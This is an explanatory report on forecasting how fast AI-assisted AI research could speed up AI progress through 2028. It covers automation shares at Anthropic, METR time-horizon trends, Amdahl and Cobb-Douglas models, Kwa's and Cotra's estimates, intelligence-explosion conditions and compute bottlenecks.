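# Forecasting the pace of AI-assisted AI research through 2028

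## What is being forecast

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving AI systems, which includes finding ideas, writing code, running experiments, analysing the results and training new models. People used to do almost all of it. AI systems now write much of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the rest, so each generation of models helps to build the next. If better models speed up research, and faster research yields better models, each improvement could speed up the next. Forecasters call the strong version of this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion. They disagree about how close it is, and about whether something other than a shortage of researchers will hold it back.

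Forecasters disagree partly because they use the word "faster" loosely. A company can hand most of its research tasks to AI and still improve its models at nearly the old pace.

### The stages of AI R&D

A project begins with the choice of an idea, such as a change to a model's design or to its training data. AI can propose and rank candidates. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on standard tests, sometimes beating human experts. The next step is to design the experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling data. AI can already do much of this, including generating artificial training data. Running an experiment may only require starting a program, but a large one uses many machines that can fail, and AI can watch for failures and help repair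 them. When the results arrive, AI can draw the charts and find patterns across runs, leaving people to decide what the patterns mean for the next experiment.

Every so often, a company does a large training run that combines the changes that worked and produces the model it will release. AI can monitor and troubleshoot this run, though Chan and colleagues found little data on how well it does so. The chips determine how long the computation itself takes.

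AI has advanced unevenly across these stages. The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering was easier to automate than generating ideas. Forecasters now use the term "research taste" for skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, and they usually treat it separately from coding.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides a more detailed list. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI, and its list is modeled on O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. The list splits the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). It describes how people do research today, so if AI systems find another route to better models, it could miss the change entirely.

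### Automation level, labour uplift and acceleration of progress

The automation level is the share of AI R&D work that AI does or leads, and it depends on how that work is counted. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the results for August 2026 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude led about 26% of the work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. The share is over 90% if work on which Claude collaborated also counts, and zero if only fully autonomous work counts.

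Labour uplift is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they get done with it. Greenblatt, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, defines it as the speed-up of a company's employees that would be as useful as the AI for making more powerful AI. Making staff ten times faster is worth more than having ten times as many, because additional people get in each other's way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days while one passes outside. The amount of code produced is a poor measure of uplift. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

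Acceleration of progress is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes a doubled rate as two years' worth of progress in one. Because gains multiply, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

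A hypothetical research team illustrates how much the three numbers can differ. The team runs one project at a time, does the steps in sequence, and shares a computing cluster that is always full.

| Step | Days before AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the idea | 1 | 1 |
| Writing and debugging code | 6 | 2 |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 30 | 30 |
| Analysing the results | 3 | 1 |
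| Whole project | 40 | 34 |

AI now leads the coding and the analysis, which used to take nine of the team's ten days of human work, so the automation level is 90%. People still spend three days checking the AI's work and one day on the remaining tasks. Human work has therefore fallen from ten days to four, which makes the labour uplift 2.5. But the project still takes 34 days instead of 40, so the team finishes projects 1.18 times as fast. Suppose also that half of the company's progress comes from better methods and half from training on more chips, and that the supply of chips grows as before. Overall progress is then about 1.09 times as fast as it was. Even if AI did all the human work instantly, overall progress would be only about 1.17 times as fast.

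The example is deliberately rigid. A real team would use its free days to pick better experiments or to get the same answer from smaller ones, so it would learn more from each day on the cluster. Published estimates therefore give a larger overall speedup than the example does, though one still well below the labour uplift. Greenblatt guessed that a threefold labour uplift would give roughly 1.6 times the overall pace, with a range from 1.4 to 1.8 depending on how much computing power limits progress. Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up labour by a factor of four to nine to double the overall pace.

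### What forecasters measure

Training compute is the computation used to train a model. Experiment compute is the computation used to test ideas, and the invented team spent thirty days waiting for it. Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computation yields. If a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. In the policy's example, both triple, so effective compute grows ninefold.

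Effective compute describes what goes into a model, but forecasters also need to know what the model can do. The basic tool for measuring this is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses tasks of many lengths to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model needs.

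A single benchmark stops being informative once models score near the top. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so models need not all be tested on the same benchmarks. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

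Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A base model has been trained on a large body of text but has not yet had the further training that prepares it for use.

None of these is a direct measure of AI research. Epoch AI argues that nobody knows how much computation it would take to match a top researcher. It also argues that the tasks used to measure the time horizon leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success.

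### Milestones

Many forecasts give a date for a milestone instead of a rate. The most widely used set comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the project's Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding". An earlier definition, in the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), required an AI that could replace the whole coding staff. An AI could meet the newer definition without meeting the earlier one, because a company might rather lose its engineers than its AI even if the AI alone would leave some of the work undone.

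The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends the idea from coding to all of research, including research taste. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is a more advanced level, at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Greenblatt proposed a stricter version that must also work at least twice as fast as the experts and cost no more than five times as much.

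Forecasters tie the Automated Coder milestone to something they can estimate, because no company is likely to dismiss its engineers to test whether the milestone has arrived. Lifland and colleagues first used the time horizon, but could not say which horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does. They came to prefer coding uplift, and Kokotajlo puts the milestone at an uplift of about twentyfold.

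### A date, a baseline and a rule

To score the claim "AI will double the pace of AI progress" as a forecast, we need a deadline, a baseline period that defines the old pace, and a rule specifying which measurement decides the outcome and who takes it.

Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Different framings of the same definition shifted estimates by ten to fifteen years. Clear terms would show what forecasters disagree about, but they would not end the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training and the same data reach very different conclusions.

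Anthropic's policy contains one of the more careful rules in use, but it still leaves room for judgement. Its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires progress at double both the rate the company would expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI. But the company need only "observe or expect" the doubling, and automation need only be a plausible cause of much of it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. The filing therefore may not settle a forecast that requires an observed doubling.

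Whether progress appears to have accelerated can depend entirely on the baseline. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time of the time horizon at about 3.6 months. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, January 2026). Against that baseline, the trend is now about 1.9 times as fast (7 ÷ 3.6). But the online essay *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, and against that baseline there has been no acceleration. Both ratios are rough, because METR has changed its tasks over the years and the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

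The same problem affects the most discussed figure of late 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra describes it as the previous twelve months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, progress on the public capability index had already roughly doubled in pace in early 2024, so a baseline from before then might turn "twice as fast" into about four times as fast. This assumes that the public and internal indices moved together, which is far from certain. An earlier baseline would also include a speed-up that probably owed little to AI doing research, since the models of early 2024 could do so little of the work.

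### Where matters stood in December 2026

Several of these measures moved quickly within a single year. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% six months later. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That assessment influenced their forecasts most, but outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

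## How faster research work becomes faster AI progress

Most forecasts of AI-assisted research use the same few equations to calculate the pace of AI progress from the share of work that AI does. Much of the disagreement among forecasters comes from the different numbers they put into those equations.

### From automated work to labour uplift

In the 1960s the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on many processors at once. The rest of the program soon accounts for most of the running time. Research behaves similarly. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it so quickly that it costs people no time at all. They can spend the whole day on what remains, so Amdahl's law gives

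speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

With half the work automated (f = 0.5), researchers get twice as much done. At f = 0.9 they get ten times as much done, and at f = 0.99 a hundred times. Going from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies output by ten, as much as the first 90% did.

If AI makes the automated part only s times faster, the speed-up falls to 1 / (1 − f + f/s). The hypothetical team from earlier handed nine of its ten days of work to AI but spent three days checking the results, so f was 0.9, s was 3, and the speed-up was 1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 2.5 instead of 10.

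In the simple formula, f should therefore count only work that people no longer spend time on, and nobody publishes that number. If f were the 26% of work that Anthropic measured as led by Claude in August 2026, the speed-up would be 1.35. The 90% share that also includes collaboration would give at least 10, and the fully autonomous share would give no speed-up.

### From labour uplift to research output

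Research output depends on experiment compute as well as labour. The usual way to combine the two is a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for production that needs more than one input:

research output = labour^a × experiment compute^b

The exponents determine how much each input affects research output. If both are 0.5, quadrupling labour while compute stays the same doubles output. Greenblatt's best guess, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With those exponents, quadrupling labour alone would raise research output about 2.15 times. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to software and one-third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress would take about a 5.3-fold increase in labour.

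That last figure depends heavily on the exponent. Greenblatt finds any exponent for labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling overall progress would take an uplift of 3.7 at an exponent of 0.7 and 21 at 0.3. Anthropic's estimate in April 2026 was higher. Its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and the company wrote that doubling progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift as it observed. Greenblatt doubted this and suspected that the staff survey mostly measured impressions rather than a well-defined uplift.

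A Cobb-Douglas function also implies that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. The more general constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function adds a parameter for how well one input replaces another. If labour replaces compute poorly, research output has a limit that more labour cannot raise, and forecasters disagree about how low that limit is.

### Why each gain takes more work

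Researchers find the easiest improvements first, a pattern that economists have also documented in other fields. Forecasters represent it with an equation from the economist Charles Jones's work on growth. If S is software efficiency and R is research output, then

growth rate of S = R / S^β

The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research output needed to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, while if β is 0.3, each doubling raises the output needed by only 23%.

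The difference grows quickly when efficiency rises as fast as it does in AI. After a year of fivefold growth, a company that wants to repeat that growth the next year needs 1.6 times as much research output if β is 0.3, and five times as much if β is 1. Companies have met this rising need by hiring people and buying chips. AI labour now adds to both, but a one-off labour uplift raises the growth rate only temporarily. To keep efficiency growing faster than before, the uplift has to keep rising.

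### Kwa's eight-parameter model

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa combined these pieces in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He wanted an alternative to the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33 parameters to his eight. In that larger model, a single parameter for whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model drops the time horizon altogether and consists of two equations:

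growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

L is human labour and C is compute. The first equation puts Amdahl's law inside a Cobb-Douglas function. As AI takes over tasks, people move to the remaining ones, and the exponents α and ζ determine how much the extra labour and compute help. Dividing by S^β adds diminishing returns.

The second equation calculates automation from capability. C × S is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of AI R&D. f follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. The curve is steepest at 50% and approaches 100% without reaching it. Kwa reasons that once AI does more than half of the work, each further step in capability should automate a constant fraction of what is left. The parameter v sets the pace of automation, and Kwa gives its inverse, 1/v,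 which is higher when automation is slower.

| Input | Value in the model |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency, January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Automated share of AI R&D (f), January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of returns, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
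| Compute | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Kwa calls these inputs educated guesses, drawn from other models and asking around. Given the range for 1/v, raising automation from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

A rough calculation shows where the model's date comes from. Effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). With 1/v in the middle of its range, the ratio of automated to unautomated work grows about 2.5 times a year. The ratio was 0.6 in January 2026 if AI did 37.5% of the work then, and it reaches 99 at 99% automation. That 165-fold increase takes about 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The median date in Kwa's simulations is later, in 2032, because growth in both compute and software efficiency slows. By 2035, research output in the simulations is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

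Kwa then varied one input at a time. Slower automation and a higher β delayed the date most, but not by much. Even β = 0.9 only moves it to 2034, and Kwa thinks the date would slip past 2036 only with both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. Labour's share hardly affects the date, because labour and compute both grow quickly in the model and either can drive progress. It does strongly affect how much a given labour uplift speeds up progress.

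Several of the omissions are deliberately cautious. In the model, AI never automates everything, people cannot work around a slow task by doing more of another, and capability never grows faster than exponentially unless the inputs do. The model also does not treat research taste as a separate skill, so it cannot represent the further acceleration that might follow if AI became much better than people at choosing experiments. It can therefore be used to forecast when automation arrives, but is of little use for forecasting what happens afterwards. It also ignores feedback through the wider economy. Kwa, who spent about 15 hours on the project, saw no feasible way to test the model against the past, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

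### What the inputs did not foresee

An automated share of 25% to 50% implies that AI was making researchers between 1.33 and 2 times as productive in January 2026. By July, Kwa had reason to think the multiplier was higher. Kwa (2026) applied the Cobb-Douglas function to a researcher's working day, using the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

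This estimate barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers will have moved much of their time away from coding, so they must code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. The time they save makes them 2.75 times as productive. If code substitutes very well, they code almost all day and need to code only 4.2 times as fast, which makes them about 3.1 times as productive.

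The number of lines is weaker evidence because AI may write longer code for the same result. Correcting for the extra length with a rough figure from an older METR experiment lowers the estimate to about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa settled on 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush objected that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. By the same square-root rule, that would make researchers only 1.6 times as productive.

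Kwa's February model gives about 1.8 for mid-May 2026 at the middle of its ranges. The gap between that and the July figure of 2.5 is wider than it looks, because the model treats automation as adding workers. The July figure describes the same workers going faster, which is worth more.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The experiment covers only one task. A 1.8-fold gain within a year is inside the model's range, but above the 1.4-fold rise that its middle values give between January and November.

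The pace of progress itself was a larger surprise. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding it up 1.7 times. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. Kwa's model would not have predicted it either. If software accounts for two-thirds of progress, a 1.7-fold acceleration means that AI has roughly doubled the output of software research. That doubling requires an automated share of 86% if α is at the very top of Kwa's range, and 96% if α is in the middle. The rough calculation above doesn't reach 96% until about 2030.

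If METR's estimate is right, at least one of Kwa's inputs was too low. AI may have automated far more of the work than he assumed, or extra labour may contribute more to progress than his α implies. The pace of progress alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Cotra's calculation

Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace to the labour uplift that would explain it. In the example from Anthropic's policy, training compute and software efficiency both triple in a normal year, so a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain in effective compute. If training compute still only triples, software efficiency must rise 27-fold, which is three normal years of software progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. If software normally accounts for two-thirds of progress instead of half, it must run 2.5 times as fast as usual. Cotra's range is therefore about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2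 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in the research behind software progress, so both exponents are 0.5. If compute stays on its old path, labour uplift has to be the square of the acceleration in software. A two- to threefold acceleration therefore gives her estimate of a four- to ninefold uplift.

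A company needs that much uplift to start progressing twice as fast. After several months at a faster pace, it has used up more of the easy ideas, so it needs more uplift to keep going. Cotra roughly guesses about tenfold for late 2026, and notes that staff at Anthropic informally report about twelvefold.

The Jones equation can be used to estimate how much this last step could add. Suppose efficiency normally triples in a year but has grown at 2.5 times its normal pace for six months. It is then about 2.3 times what it would otherwise have been. Without diminishing returns, the uplift required to sustain that pace would be 2.5 squared, or about 6. With β = 0.3 it rises to 10, with β = 0.65 to 18, and with β = 1 to more than 30. Cotra's tenfold figure is therefore consistent with fairly mild diminishing returns, at the low end of Kwa's range.

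Squaring also magnifies any error in the starting number. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If software makes up two-thirds of progress, an acceleration of 1.4 needs an uplift of only about 2.6, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. An acceleration of 1.1 needs 1.3, and one of 2.9 needs about 15. The agreement between ten and twelve is reassuring, but the calculation could have matched quite a wide range of survey answers.

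The chain also assumes that compute kept growing along its earlier trend. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but experiment compute is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more experiment compute. If experiment compute had grown in proportion to labour uplift, the squaring step would be unnecessary, and a labour uplift of 2.5 to 3 would have been enough to explain the acceleration.

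### When progress keeps accelerating without more compute

A doubling in the pace of research doesn't necessarily lead to another. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, thinks companies may soon see a fourfold speed-up and then an eightfold one. Whether that happens depends on how the gains from better AI compare with the growing difficulty of research. Forecasters test this by asking whether progress would still accelerate if compute stopped growing. They call such acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

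Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Each stage may amplify or weaken what it receives. In terms of the equations above, suppose that 1% more software efficiency brings a% more labour, that 1% more labour brings α% more research output, and that 1% more output can sustain a level of efficiency 1/β% higher. The condition for acceleration is then

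a × α / β > 1

With a = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.65, the product is 0.77, and each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 10%. If labour grew twice as fast as efficiency (a = 2), the product would be 1.54, and each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 27%. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) express the condition for accelerating growth as returns to software R&D greater than one. Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, has simulated the loop with labour growing in proportion to software, which corresponds to a = 1. The simulation also caps software efficiency, so even an explosion eventually ends.

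Davidson thinks the 2026 evidence is most relevant to the stage where capability turns into labour. Anthropic's research labour seems to have grown far more than he would have expected from models that improved by about two years' worth of normal progress. One possible explanation is Amdahl's law, under which a small gain in capability that raises automation from 90% to 95% doubles the speed-up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates this effect from a second one, in which AI needs less computation for tasks it could already do, so the same chips supply more labour. Either effect could be large at a company while the other is small.

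Davidson changed his mind only slightly about how labour turns into research effort. Progress sped up while growth in training compute did not, which counts against the most extreme view, that more labour barely helps without more chips. He finds it more plausible that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, but the evidence does not test that. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that, under a CES function in which labour is a poor substitute for compute, research effort with fixed compute can never exceed a certain level. Growth could then accelerate without limit only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers could have set off an intelligence explosion by themselves, which the paper describes as fairly implausible.

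Davidson also worried that researchers with a fixed supply of chips might never benefit from some algorithms, because those algorithms help only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he concluded that this problem probably weakens the feedback loop only a little. His conclusion relies on a guess about how companies measure algorithmic progress, and he asked them to publish the data that would settle the question.

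The stage from research effort to capability looks a bit stronger to Davidson than it did before. METR thought that causes other than AI had contributed to the faster progress in late 2025, and he reads this as a sign that a given amount of research effort now yields more. Unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up, someone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour has to conclude that research effort has become more productive, so some part of the loop is stronger than it seemed in either case. Davidson still thinks an explosion may or may not happen, and he is less convinced of one than Lifland and colleagues are.

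Automation would speed up progress even if the loop did not meet the condition. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates the size of this speed-up, assuming that compute grows at a constant rate. As a rough illustration, with Kwa's growth rates for people and chips, α and ζ at 0.5, and β at 0.65, software efficiency would eventually grow about 3.6-fold a year if only people did the research. If AI did all of it, and labour grew in proportion to both compute and software efficiency, the growth rate would level off at about five times as high, measured on a logarithmic scale.

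## Whether computing power will limit the speed-up

AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run on chips. Researchers usually cannot work out from theory whether a change to a model will help, and small tests can mislead them. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and described many changes that looked good at small scale but not at large scale. A company that adds AI labour without adding chips can choose and design its experiments better, but sceptics of an intelligence explosion expect those gains to run out. Because each improvement takes more experiments to find than the last, they expect progress to slow after that, however much AI labour the company adds.

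Most of the debate concerns the compute needed for experiments, but chips could also run short for training models or for running the AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats training compute and the inference compute that runs the AI researchers as separate bottlenecks.

### How well labour replaces compute

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the same output at the lowest cost will raise its compute per worker by σ%. In the CES function, with equal weights and both inputs starting at 1,

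research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is above 1, or exactly 1 (the Cobb-Douglas function), enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows and output approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). The table shows research output when labour grows and compute stays the same.

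| σ | Labour replaces compute | Output with 10× labour | Output with 1,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Well | 4.6 | 330 | None |
| 1 | Moderately | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.83 | Somewhat poorly | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | Poorly | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.2 | Hardly at all | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Apart from the last row, the results for a tenfold increase in labour are fairly close together. They spread out only when labour grows much further, so forecasters can learn little from a modest increase about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

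This is also why Kwa was comfortable using a Cobb-Douglas function. In his note for METR, he reports that the AI Futures Model has a median ρ of −0.15, which implies a ceiling of about 100. He expected the ratio of labour to compute to change only 10- to 100-fold over the period he modelled. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output tenfold under Cobb-Douglas and 6.8-fold with a ρ of −0.15.

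### The comparison with factories

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that limited computing power would keep the speed-up small. Of the software fields they considered, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each increasing three- to fourfold a year. They took this as a sign that experiments matter, but it didn't show how well labour could replace them. To estimate that, they used a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. With an elasticity that low, Erdil and Barnett argued, a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

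One argument from early 2025 was that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically speeding up science. This was reasonable at the time, but Anthropic's progress has since roughly doubled in pace, so it is now weaker evidence against a large speed-up.

Eth and Davidson's 2025 report used a Cobb-Douglas function, which implies no ceiling on the speed-up. Davidson defended a position close to this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first calculated that, if the manufacturing estimate applied to AI, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast. Economists' estimates from other settings give ceilings between 2 and 100, and Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible. In a survey by Lifland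 and Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they were right, human talent alone could produce a speed-up as large as the manufacturing ceiling allows for any number of superintelligent AIs.

Davidson also doubted that estimates from factories apply to AI research at all:

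- They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude.
- They measure the effect of more workers, but AI researchers may also become smarter and faster.
- Elasticities are higher over long periods, possibly because firms reorganise to use whatever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.
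- There are several ways to improve AI, such as running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early or building better software around an existing model. A company needs only one that uses little compute.

He concluded that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. He thought it would make little difference at first which end of that range was right. But the formula above gives results that already differ threefold between the two ends once labour has grown a thousandfold.

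Davidson's and Ho's forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute would rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives software progress of that size about a 15% chance.

### Counting chips or counting experiments

The answer also depends on whether the scarce input is chips or experiments. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed for a given level of capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Davidson therefore argues that the supply of experiments would grow during an intelligence explosion even if the supply of chips did not. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and better algorithms do not increase the number of those. Davidson answers that the world can run far fewer such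 experiments now than ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, and that algorithmic progress did not slow down as a result.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure both versions. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. They looked at how compute per employee changed as staff became more expensive relative to compute.

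In the version that counts raw compute, compute became much cheaper relative to staff. The companies bought so much more of it per employee that wages fell as a share of their spending, as one would expect if compute replaces labour easily. The estimate of σ was 2.58.

The other version counts how many frontier-size experiments a company could run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Models were growing so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, but companies still spent a rising share of their money on compute, as would be expected if staff could not replace experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model because the elasticity cannot be negative, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity of zero, a tenfold rise in labour alone would produce no speed-up.

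The data were too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong fraction would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but if it changed much, both estimates could be wrong. The estimate for frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption holds the number of those experiments constant. When they calculated computing prices differently, the estimate for raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is low enough to imply a ceiling. The estimate for frontier experiments stayed near or below zero in every check.

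How much computing power limits the speed-up depends largely on how small an informative experiment can be. If researchers can predict how a method will perform at the frontier from tests a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. This ability would not change Whitfill and Wu's conclusions if it stayed fixed, but AI that kept getting better at it would allow more useful experiments without more chips. In a November 2025 essay listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Ho and Whitfill argued that the debate rested on shaky data and needed experiments of its own.

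### Gains that appear only at larger scale

Some algorithms save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. Even if AI researchers could discover such an algorithm with tiny experiments, a company would need larger runs to get the full benefit. A shortage of compute for training could therefore limit progress even if researchers had enough for their experiments.

Ho's main evidence comes from experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. In training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. In runs thirty times larger, it was 26 times as efficient. Extrapolating the results to 10^23 operations, close to the frontier in the dataset they used, gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from the LSTM to a modern Transformer. Most of that gain comes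 from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

A company can therefore appear to make rapid software progress just by training larger models. Between the two measured points, the Transformer's advantage grew roughly as the 0.42 power of training compute. If that held generally, a company that quadrupled its training compute every year would record a 1.8-fold annual gain in software efficiency without discovering anything new. The annual gain would end if its training runs stopped growing.

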